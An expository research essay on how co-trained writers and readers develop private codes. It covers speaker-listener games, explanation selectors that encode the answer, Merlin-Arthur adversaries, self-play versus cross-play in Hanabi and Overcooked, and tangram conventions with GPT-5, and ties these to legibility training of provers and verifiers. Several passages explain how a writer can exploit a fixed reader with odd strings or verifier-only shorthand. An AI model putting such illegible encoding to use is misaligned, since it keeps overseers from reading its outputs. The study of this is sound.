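The loss is therefore the ambiguity of the messages plus the mismatch between this listener and the ideal one. As an invented example, suppose a listener who has learned a code assigns 98% probability to the object it associates with a word and 1% to each of the other two. Using natural logarithms, the results for the three-object game are as follows.

| Speaker's words | Listener | Ambiguity | Mismatch | Loss |
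|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each object | Training partner | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One for each object | Newcomer who guesses evenly | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| One for each object | From another pair, with one matching word | 0 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| The same for every object | Newcomer who guesses evenly | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The newcomer has the same loss whether the speaker uses a perfect code or always sends the same word. A message in the perfect code contains all the information about the object, but the newcomer can't decode it. The listener from another pair does worse than the newcomer because it is confidently wrong about two objects out of three.

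The speaker and listener can both reduce the mismatch, but only the speaker can reduce the ambiguity. If the listener always adapts fully to the speaker's code, the mismatch stays at zero and the loss equals the ambiguity, H(X | M), which is the same for all six codes. Training then does not favour a code that outsiders know over one that they don't.

Rita and colleagues prove a similar split for other shared rewards, including plain accuracy. Their proof does not cover the whole prover-verifier game, because the sneaky prover and the verifier have opposing aims. But a verifier's score for a helpful solution also depends on both what the text contains and how that verifier reads it.

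### New objects are not new readers

Rita and colleagues then measured the two parts in neural networks. Their objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and the speaker described them in up to ten symbols. The pair trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. When both networks learned continuously, the ambiguity soon fell to almost nothing for both the training objects and the others. The mismatch kept shrinking on the training objects but grew on the others. The speaker had found an unambiguous language, but its partner was learning to understand only the part used in training.

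They tried two other schedules, both of which restarted the listener from scratch after every update to the speaker. One trained the new listener for a set number of steps, and the other trained it until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. To compare the resulting languages, they froze each speaker, trained a fresh listener on its messages about the training objects, and tested that listener on unseen objects.

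| How the original listener learned | Fresh listener's score on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Continuously, alongside the speaker | 0.58 |
| Restarted each time, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 |
| Restarted each time, stopped early | 0.95 |

When the restarted listener trained for more than about 250 steps, it overfit the training objects, and the speaker's language became almost as poor as under continuous training. But the score also fell, by about 15 points, when Rita and colleagues removed the mismatch from the speaker's loss altogether, so that the speaker took no account of its listener. Some pressure to suit a learner seems to give a language its regularity.

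These results show generalisation to new objects, not to new readers. Like Cetin and colleagues' students, the fresh listener had studied thousands of examples before its test, so its score of 0.95 shows only that a listener who learns the code can apply it to new objects. Restarting the listener doesn't bring the code closer to any outside language either, because every new listener learns from the same speaker.

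### A reader that learns and a reader that stays fixed

When a writer and reader both begin without a language and learn together, they can settle on any unambiguous code. If the reader is frozen and already learned its language from human text, the writer can't teach it anything. The writer's best message for each meaning x is then the m for which ρ(x | m) is highest, given how the reader already responds. Those responses come from human text, so ordinary words usually work well. This is why West and colleagues' stronger model adopted the German or Serbian of a partner that never changed, rather than inventing a third language.

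The message that works best on one reader may be an unusual string of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and no reader was trained on more than a tiny fraction of them. Its responses to the rest are by-products of what it learned from other text, and some of those responses may be stronger than its response to plain wording.

Take an invented case in which the writer has to tell the reader to choose the left of two boxes.

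| Message | Frozen reader chooses left | Person chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| "left" | 90% | 99% |
| "zelk oo" | 97% | 50% |

Suppose another odd string works equally well for the right box. Switching to the odd strings then raises the reader's chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 97%, so a writer rewarded with the log probability of the correct choice gains log(0.97/0.90), or about 0.075. A person's chance falls from near certainty to 50%.

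Whether the writer makes the switch depends on the KL penalty. With a coefficient β, the reward after the penalty is highest when training multiplies the original odds of the string over the plain word by e^(0.075/β). At β = 0.01, that is a factor of about 1,800, so if the original model would have written "zelk oo" once in a million times, the trained writer still hardly ever uses it. At β = 0.001, the factor has 33 digits and the writer uses nothing else. If an unusual but grammatical phrase gives the same gain and confuses people as much, but the original model would have written it once in a thousand times, the writer uses it about 64% of the time at β = 0.01. The penalty is therefore much better at stopping gibberish than mildly odd English, which people are also less likely to notice.

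Kirchner and colleagues' verifier falls between the two cases. It stays fixed while the prover learns and can read ordinary mathematical English from the start, but it can pick up earlier provers' habits when it is trained on their solutions. It also had large quirks of its own, as the high score it gave the lemonade solution shows.

### Explanations that encoded the answer

Researchers encountered co-trained codes years before anyone applied legibility training to language models. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced a two-part classifier. A selector picks out a small piece of the input, and a predictor classifies the input from that piece alone. The two parts train together to make the prediction accurate. The selected piece is meant to explain the prediction, because the predictor saw nothing else.

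Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, pointed out that the selector and predictor can end up using a code that nobody intended. For example, the selector might always pick the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The predictor could then classify every review correctly from the word's position, but a person given the word "the" as an explanation would learn nothing.

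Yu and colleagues found signs of something similar in practice. Their data were reviews of how beers looked, most of which began by describing the colour. In one very positive review, the original system ignored the "huge tan" head and "thick lacing" and selected the words "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suggest that the system's two models had come to use some colour words to signal a good review and others to signal a bad one. The supposed code also carried over poorly to new reviews, where the system reached 76.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for a predictor that read the whole review.

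Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a starker example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. They trained an existing system, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and allowed its selector to reveal only one pixel of each image to the predictor. The predictor identified the right digit 96.0% of the time. Nobody can recognise a digit from one pixel, but the selector had access to the whole image. It identified the digit and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

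To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on random sets of pixels. It learned which digits a set of pixels suggests without being trained on the selector's choices. They also built REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random pixels, so the selector has to suit a reader that isn't adapting to it. Their control, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation method as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

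| System | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another existing system | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits to choose from, 11.4% is little better than guessing. The first column doesn't show this, and L2X has the best score of the four there. Comparing BASE-X with REAL-X suggests that joint training caused most of the drop in accuracy.

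Two radiologists also preferred the explanations from REAL-X, the system with the independently trained predictor. They looked at 50 chest X-rays and ranked the four systems by whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. The study didn't test the radiologists' diagnoses, but the difference in rank is large. This result is some of the clearest evidence that stopping a reader from adapting to the writer can help people.

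Jethani and colleagues also criticise an older way of checking explanations, by training a new predictor on the selected pieces and seeing how well it does. If the pieces contain a code, the new predictor learns the code and the explanations pass. Rita and colleagues' fresh listener would have the same limitation if it were used to test readability, though they used it for another purpose.

The problem also occurs in more recent systems. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that a selector can create a false link between a feature and a label even where the original data contain none. In one of their examples, the selector picks a full stop as the explanation for a positive beer review. They also trained a predictor on random snippets making up a tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on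 full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so they evidently held little information about the reviewer's opinion. Much of the 95% probably came from memorisation, because the snippet-trained predictor did badly on new reviews. But in joint training, the selector learns to keep selecting whatever the predictor relies on, so a chance association can become a code between them.

All these systems had an easier task than a model writing out a solution, because they only had to convey one of two labels, or one of ten, and could invent the code from scratch. But a verifier in the prover-verifier game also needs only one bit, which is whether the solution is right.

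### What an adversary can remove

A private code for "this is correct" is easy to forge once somebody has an incentive to. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which show both sea and sky. A selector called Merlin shows a classifier called Arthur a patch of sea if the picture is of a boat and a patch of sky if it is of an island. Arthur is always right, though neither patch has anything to do with the class. A second selector, Morgana, then tries to make Arthur name the wrong class, and Arthur can't tell who sent the patch. Morgana sends sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur says "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin then has to show something that only boats or only islands have.

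An experiment on census data tested this with a classifier that was supposed to accept only men. Merlin could send one fact about each person and was penalized for sending the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur could tell a person's sex from which kind of fact it received. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to sending the sex openly. When the penalty was raised, Merlin stopped sending it, and accuracy fell to 45%.

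Liu and colleagues use a similar attack on beer reviews. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as praise, the attacker picks a full stop out of a bad review and the predictor calls the review good. They then train the predictor to give even odds on whatever the attacker selects. The attacks succeeded very often before this training and about half the time afterwards, as random choices would. The selected words also overlapped more with the words people had marked as relevant. The largest gain over the original design was from 48.8 to 57.8 on the standard overlap score, which runs from 0 to 100.

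In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the sneaky prover plays Morgana's part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones in the verifier's training data contain the phrase "as required". If half of all solutions are correct, the phrase raises the chance that a solution is correct from 50% to 89%, and the verifier learns to reward it. The sneaky prover then scores higher by using the phrase too. Once 80% of incorrect solutions also contain it, the chance returns to 50%, and rewarding the phrase no longer makes a newly trained verifier more accurate. This fits their finding that the helpful and sneaky styles were almost impossible to tell apart by the last round.

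The sneaky prover learns to imitate the helpful prover's style only if the reward encourages it. The main reward forced the sneaky prover to be convincing from the start. An alternative reward put correctness first, giving it a fixed penalty for each correct answer and the verifier's score for each wrong one. The quickest way to increase this reward was probably to give wrong answers in whatever style was easiest to produce. Kirchner and colleagues saw the sneaky prover's accuracy collapse quickly while its scores rose slowly, and the two provers' styles stayed distinct.

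An adversary can also be too weak to find the code. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower limit on how informative Merlin's features are, measured by their precision, which is the average chance that another picture with the same feature belongs to the same class. For two classes of equal size,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − k / (1 − ε_c + k), with k = κ · ε_s / α

Here ε_c is the rate at which Arthur fails on Merlin's features, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each measured on the class where it is higher. The quantity α is Morgana's success relative to Merlin's on pictures where Morgana could find one of Merlin's features, and κ measures a kind of lopsidedness in the data. Suppose Arthur fails 5% of the time with Merlin, Morgana fools him 1% of the time, and κ is 1. If Morgana is as successful as Merlin on those pictures, the guaranteed precision is 0.94. It drops to 0.85 if she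 is a tenth as successful, and to 0.44 if she is a hundredth as successful, which is worthless because guessing gives 0.5. The same 1% rate of successful attacks therefore guarantees much less when the attacker is weak.

The term κ covers cases in which even a perfect adversary can exploit very few inputs, although the features are uninformative. For example, suppose there are 14 pictures in two classes. The first class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with all six fruits. The second has six pictures with a single fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Each individual fish and fruit appears once in each class, so none of them indicates the class on its own. Merlin can still show a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right about 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit this scheme only in the two pictures with six items.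 As the number of fish and fruit grows, the share of pictures she can exploit shrinks towards zero, while each feature remains uninformative.

Yu and colleagues tried to fix this by adding an adversary that classified the review from the words the selector had left out. In one cooperative version of their system, accuracy was 85.8% from the left-out words and 87.0% from the selected words. With the adversary, these figures fell to 73.6% and 85.3%, so the explanation contained more of the useful words. But Wäldchen and colleagues show that the scheme with fish and fruit would also get past this adversary, except in a few pictures.

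Legibility training has a more basic limit, because this kind of adversary tests whether false claims can fool the verifier, not whether other readers can understand the messages. Suppose a problem reduces to 3x + 5 = 26, so the answer is 7. The helpful prover ends its solution with "7 @ 26", which the verifier has learned to read as "put 7 into the left-hand side and you get 26". The verifier does the calculation, checks the result against the equation and accepts. A sneaky prover arguing for 8 can write "8 @ 29", which doesn't match the equation, or "8 @ 26", which is wrong arithmetic. The verifier rejects both. The notation therefore supports completeness and soundness for this verifier, however hard the sneaky prover tries, even though a person would have no idea what "7 @ 26" means.

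This example is invented, and the fact that Kirchner and colleagues' contractors improved suggests that the solutions they read contained nothing so blatant. But a milder shorthand, such as a half-line check that any other reader would need spelled out, would be just as safe from attack. The sneaky prover can't use a valid check to make a wrong solution convincing, so training against that prover wouldn't teach the verifier to reject the shorthand.

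## Agents that coordinate with their training partner and fail with others

A shorthand that no adversary can exploit still fails with a reader that never learned it, and the direct way to detect this is to test with such a reader. Researchers who train agents for cooperative games have run this kind of test for years. They usually train agents by self-play, in which one learning algorithm controls all the players and improves them together. They then test the agents by cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together without having practiced together. The cross-play gap is the score with the training partner minus the score with other partners.

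### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice. Two players who can't communicate each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they earn 1.0 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. The nine levers have no labels, so strangers can't both decide to pull the leftmost one, for example.

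A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine levers with a reward of 1.0 and earns that reward every time. Another pair has only a one-in-nine chance of settling on the same lever, so a player from one pair and a player from the other earn 1/9 × 1.0, or about 0.11, on average when they play together. Two strangers who both choose the tenth lever earn 0.9 every time, and they can both find it because it is the only lever with that reward. Self-play never leads to the tenth lever because choosing it with the training partner earns 0.1 less.

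The 0.9 lever is the better choice only if the stranger has also prepared to play with strangers. Most self-play agents pull one of the other nine levers, so a player paired with such an agent would do better to pick among those nine at random, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*.

### Training against shuffled versions of oneself

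Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what training maximises. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two players with strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises

J_OP = E_φ[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry, meaning a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's strategy after the relabelling. In the lever game, φ can be any reshuffling of the nine equal levers. In practice, each player sees its own relabelled version of the game in every training episode, so a code that depends on particular labels stops working.

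Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine. After the shuffle, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average score is

0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is 0.11 if p is 0 and 0.9 if p is 1, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, other-play agents chose the 0.9 lever with both their training partners and new partners.

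### Hanabi with machines and with people

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) sets out the rules. The team builds a sequence from 1 to 5 in each of five colours and earns a point per card, for a maximum of 25. A player can spend one of eight tokens to give a truthful hint, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand. The team loses a life for each wrongly played card, and the game ends when it has lost three.

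Hu and colleagues used reorderings of the colours as symmetries. They started from an existing self-play method called SAD and also tried adding a side task of predicting whether an agent's own cards are playable. For each combination, they trained 12 agents that differed in network design and random starting point.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
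| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't show how an agent will perform with a partner it didn't train with. In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, a hint about a certain colour meant "discard your first card" to one player and "play your second card" to the other.

Other-play prevents codes that depend on a particular colour, but agents can still learn other codes. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Cross-play was nearly perfect for the simplest networks trained with other-play and got worse as the networks became more complex and found more varied strategies.

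Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

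That is a large difference, but the self-play agent still scored a respectable 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. A respectable cross-play score therefore did not guarantee that people could play with the agent.

### When several solutions tie

Other-play works in the lever game because one lever stands out. Treutlein and colleagues show what can go wrong when no lever does. In their game, two players each choose between two identical levers in each of two rounds. They gain a point if they match and lose one if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can guarantee a second match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again.

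Both plans earn 0.5 on average, because the first round averages zero and the players then gain a guaranteed point in the half of games where they matched. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always lose a point in those games, and the average falls to −0.5. Shuffling the labels can't determine which plan to use, because "repeat" means "repeat" whatever the levers are called. Some other-play runs learned to repeat and others to switch, and agents with different plans failed to coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties like this may help explain why other-play left a gap of more than eight points in Hanabi when Hu and colleagues used it without card prediction.

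Treutlein and colleagues fixed the problem by having each run train up to 32 candidates and keep the one that a scoring network rated highest. The network's weights were random, but every run used the same ones. Agents then coordinated almost perfectly, but they consider the fix unsatisfactory because strangers would not have agreed in advance on an arbitrary scoring network. Strangers might, however, share a bias towards simplicity, which would favour repeating.

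Small changes to a game can remove the tie. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with three levers. Players who matched should repeat their choice, because they couldn't agree on which of the two unused levers to switch to. Players who didn't match can both move to the one lever nobody pulled. Agents can also settle a tie during play if they have a cue to guide them. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), separately trained agents can tell what their partner is attending to and use this to converge on the same card.

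### Signals on a kitchen counter

Another popular test was Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering dishes. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that most of the game's cross-play gap arose because unfamiliar partners moved differently and put agents in situations they had never seen, rather than because of conventions. When the researchers let agents begin training games from positions that mixed pairs had reached, the gap fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another, even though each agent still trained only with its own partner. A held-out reader might likewise struggle with a text because its style is unfamiliar, even if it contains no private code.

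Gessler and colleagues therefore designed six kitchens in which cooks have to communicate. In some, only one cook can see which recipe is due. Self-play agents learned to signal the recipe, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. A partner they haven't trained with doesn't know what the signal means, and either stops working or keeps delivering the wrong dish. In two of the kitchens, the informed cook can also press a button that displays the recipe, but this deducts points. The table gives the scores for the simpler of these two, with ten agents per method. Scores can be negative because cooks lose points for mistakes.

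| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Self-play with extra starting positions | 156 | −17 |
| Other-play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious co-play | 64 | 46 |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. It has the smallest gap between performance with its own partner and with others, partly because it does badly even with its own partner. None of the four methods both closed this gap and scored well in any of the six kitchens.

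### More symmetries or more randomness

Other-play requires researchers to know a game's symmetries in advance, and it covers only relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Muglich and colleagues use a broader class, expected return symmetries. These are changes to actions and observations that turn any strategy optimal with its own partner into another optimal one, even if they alter the game. Suppose two players must take the same route, and one route gives a point now while the other gives a point later. Swapping the routes changes when the reward arrives, so other-play doesn't cover the swap. But both routes give the same total reward, and separately trained pairs can clash over which to take.

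Agents can learn such symmetries by experimenting with a collection of self-play strategies, and then use them for other-play. In Hanabi, standard agents scored 24.04 in self-play and 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 reorderings of the colours raised cross-play to 8.61, while 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64 and lowered self-play by only 0.3 points. The method worked much less well in OvercookedV2. In the kitchen from the table above, cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap shrank mainly because self-play scores fell. The method also fails in the game with two levers, where no symmetry in this class turns repeating into switching.

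In Hanabi, an even simpler change closed the gap almost completely. Developers often add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep an agent's choices random, and enough randomness prevents a chance preference from growing into a code. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, raised the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05. Two-player cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores hardly moved (24.51 to 24.48). With four players, cross-play scores rose from 0.31 to 24.10. The researchers also prove that, in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same strategy, which treats interchangeable options alike.

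But that strategy can be a poor one. In an example game from Forkel and colleagues, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. A private light code earns 10 with the training partner but averages zero between strangers, because half of all pairs use the opposite code. Showing the animal earns 7 with anyone, and a large enough entropy bonus makes agents choose it. If Alice has to give up 8 points to show the animal, showing it still earns 2, which is better than ending the game. Yet agents with a large enough bonus to avoid the code now end the game, because the bonus makes Bob too random for Alice to rely on him to guess correctly, even after he sees the animal.

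### Agreeing with other runs and agreeing with people

Most of these scores come from pairing agents trained by the same program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* whether this makes the test too easy. They compared 11 versions of other-play that differed in technical details, using another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions. At least for other-play in Yokai, the test therefore seems to be a fair measure of how well agents from independent teams using the same method would coordinate.

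People don't use any of these methods. Testing with people is expensive, so researchers increasingly substitute agents that imitate recorded human play, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) notes. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) used bots trained on human Hanabi games in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They also tried a new kind of player, a program written by a language model. The model had two hours to write and revise each program, and could test the program only with copies of itself. Its instructions were to do well with independently written partners and avoid private conventions.

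| Two-player Hanabi agent | With other runs of the same method | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, small entropy bonus | 15.63 | 13.60 |
| Self-play, large entropy bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 |
| Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 |
| Self-play guided by a program by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 |

The large entropy bonus made agents from separate runs almost perfectly compatible with each other, but they did no better with the humanlike bots, and possibly worse. All the runs had converged on the same nonhuman way of playing. The agent in the last row did best with the bots. It learned by self-play but was penalized for departing from the moves of a program whose author had received a written description of conventions that human players use.

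Language models also nearly closed the gap in most of the OvercookedV2 kitchens. In the kitchen from the earlier table, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 with themselves and 137 with each other. Larger gaps remained in other kitchens. In one, where cooks have to develop a code as they play, programs written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with themselves and 120 with each other. Memorised solutions probably don't explain the success, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also worked well together in two new ones. But Chirra and colleagues accept that common knowledge from pretraining may have helped.

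When they told the models to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher and had larger gaps.

### How far this carries over to text

Most of these agents start without a shared language, and both sides learn. In legibility training, the reader is a weaker language model that can already read human text, and it may stay fixed. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude the labels and common background that help people coordinate. Their example is two friends who lose each other in New York and might both think of the same landmark. Language models share much of this background. *ConventionPlay* (2026) gives English and French as examples of conventions, and a stronger model, its training reader and almost any held-out reader all know English. A collapse like the one from 23.97 to 2.52 is therefore unlikely if legibility training starts from ordinary prose.

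A reader also has an easier task than a player in the lever game, who must make the same choice as a stranger. A solution can use either "subtract 5 from both sides" or "take 5 away from each side", because anyone who reads English understands both. Arbitrary choices become a problem when English alone doesn't make the meaning clear, as with a skipped step.

Hanabi is closer to legibility training than the lever game is, because its hints have a public meaning. A hint about blue cards is always true, and every player understands its literal meaning. Self-play agents still gave these hints a second, private meaning, such as "discard your first card". A sentence in a solution could similarly be true and readable while its wording or position has a second meaning for the training reader.

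Chirra and colleagues' results suggest that knowing human conventions doesn't remove the incentive either, since the same models produced larger gaps when only the score with their own partner counted. Legibility training also rewards success with one partner. However, each model in that experiment wrote the program for both players and so could build the same code into both, whereas a prover has no such control over its verifier.

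## Conventions formed during a conversation, by people and by language models

Within a few minutes, two people who keep describing the same odd shapes to each other develop short names for them that would puzzle anyone else. Language models can do something similar without any change to their weights, because a model reads the whole conversation so far before it writes its next message, and patterns in that text influence how it reads and writes. Researchers call this in-context learning. A training reader with frozen weights can therefore still pick up a writer's private habits if it sees enough of the writer's earlier text.

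### How two people arrive at "the ice skater"

In the classic experiment, from *Referring as a Collaborative Process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), two people who could not see each other had the same 12 tangrams, which are figures built from simple geometric pieces. One person, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could arrange them in the director's order. They did this six times, with a different order each time. Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and about eight in the last. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and eventually called it "the ice skater".

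The matchers contributed a good deal by asking questions and offering their own descriptions, and the director usually moved on only when both partners were satisfied. Another pair might have seen a ballerina in the same figure. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2020) ran the task with many more pairs in *Characterizing the Dynamics of Learning in Repeated Reference Games* and found that descriptions became more stable within each pair but increasingly different between pairs.

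People hold on to such names even when a simpler one would do. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Brennan and Clark (1996) had pairs match pictures of everyday objects. When a set contained several shoes, the speaker had to be specific and might say "loafer". In later sets the loafer was the only shoe, so "shoe" would have been enough, but many speakers kept saying "loafer" to the same partner. Brennan and Clark concluded that each pair had made a temporary agreement about how to think of the object, which they called a conceptual pact. Speakers were more likely to go back to "shoe" with a new partner, so people evidently keep track of whom they share a pact with.

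### Overhearers

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Schober and Clark (1989) tested how well outsiders understand such a conversation. Listeners heard the director and the matcher and tried to arrange the figures themselves, but could not speak. Those who heard every word from the first round on placed most figures correctly, but fewer than the matchers did. Listeners did even worse if they joined after the early rounds.

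Listeners who joined late had missed the explanations behind the short names, but those who heard everything from the start were also at a disadvantage, which must have another cause. A matcher who is unsure can ask which arm is raised, and the director keeps talking until the matcher understands. The director then stops, even if an overhearer needs one more detail.

A training reader is like the matcher, and held-out readers are like the overhearers, so held-out readers will probably understand the text less well even if it contains nothing resembling a code. But the early overhearers did only modestly worse than the matchers, and tangrams are unusually hard to name. Two readers are much less likely to interpret a line of arithmetic differently.

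### From one partner to a community

Conventions do spread beyond the pairs that made them, or there would be no languages. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *From Partners to Populations*, explain this as inference on two levels. A speaker has beliefs about how each partner uses words and about how people in general use them, and every conversation informs both:

P(Θ, φ₁, …, φ_K | D) ∝ P(Θ) · ∏ₖ [ P(φ_k | Θ) · P(D_k | φ_k) ]

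Here Θ is the community's usage, φ_k is partner k's usage, D_k is the speaker's history with that partner, and D is all of these histories. The term P(φ_k | Θ) relates each partner's usage to the community's. The speaker has no history with a stranger, so relies on Θ.

As a simplified example, suppose a speaker wants to estimate what share of people would understand "the ice skater" as the name of a certain figure, and starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If s out of n people understand it, the speaker should estimate that (s + 1)/(n + 2) of the population would. The estimate is 2/3 after one person understands and 11/12 after ten different people do. But ten successes with the same person leave it at 2/3, because someone who has understood the name once will nearly always understand it again. Similarly, when a prover convinces one verifier thousands of times,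 the results are evidence about only one reader.

Hawkins and colleagues tested their account with groups of four people, each of whom played the tangram game with the other three in turn. Speakers went back to longer descriptions whenever they met a new partner, but these opening descriptions became shorter from one partner to the next, as speakers came to expect that a name would work with the rest of the group.

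Language models can also form conventions across a whole group. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, describes groups of 24 to 200 agents, each run by a language model. Randomly paired agents each chose a name from a shared list. They earned a reward if their choices matched, and otherwise received a penalty and saw each other's choice. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the groups settled on common names. The names were letters or random strings, so a convention shared by 200 agents could still mean nothing to a person. Changing partners keeps a convention from depending on any one partner, but the convention is still shared only within the group that formed it.

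### GPT-5 with people and with a copy of itself

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of pair at the tangram game: two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 (run in October 2025), and one person with GPT-5. Each pair saw the same grid of ten figures for 50 turns, divided into five blocks, and every figure was the target once per block. After every turn, the partners swapped roles and both learned which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had picked. The model received the same instructions as the people, plus details of the answer format. People did not know whether their partner was human. Of the 168 students who signed up, 109 finished.

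The researchers measured how often the matcher was right, how many words the director used, and how much each description overlapped with the pair's previous description of the same figure. They calculated overlap by dividing the number of distinct words the two descriptions shared by the total number of distinct words across both. For example, "leaping dancer with arm raised" and "leaping dancer" share two of five words, so their overlap is 0.4.

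| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, by the end | Words, start to end | Overlap, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 to 56 | highest throughout, about twice the human pairs' by the end |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

GPT-5 began about as badly with its copy as with a person. The copies therefore did not already understand each other's descriptions and had to learn to from the feedback. They reached 86% by the second block. Pairs of GPT-5 and a person gained 16 points over the whole game, so a gap of nearly 30 points opened within a single conversation, without any change to the model's weights.

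Shortening a description lowers its overlap score. A pair that cuts 20 words to six and adds no new ones scores only 0.30, even if it keeps the same name for the figure. GPT-5 could score much higher by repeating a 56-word description almost unchanged, so the copies' higher score doesn't mean that their conventions were twice as strong as people's.

People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the descriptions. It classed 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12% as geometry. For two copies of GPT-5, it classed only 5% as pure analogies, 38% as geometry and the rest as a mix of the two. When a person was paired with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that the model did not adopt. GPT-5 repeated wording that had worked when its partner was a copy of itself, but with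 a person it was no more likely to reuse its own wording for a figure after the person had understood it than after a failure.

These differences could be a matter of style, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with a new prompt instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They had adjusted the prompt in games between copies of the model until the descriptions resembled human ones. The description of a figure might start as "leaping dancer" with a long list of details about its head, arms and legs, and end as just "leaping dancer".

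With this prompt, messages in GPT-5's games with people were as short as those in games between two people, and used about the same mix of analogies and geometry. The model also began to repeat descriptions that had worked. Its partners thought it was human 59% of the time, compared with 12% under the original prompt and 84% for real people. Accuracy improved slightly over the original prompt, but mixed pairs were still far less accurate than human pairs and reused fewer words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the humanlike prompt had short messages, high accuracy and high word overlap.

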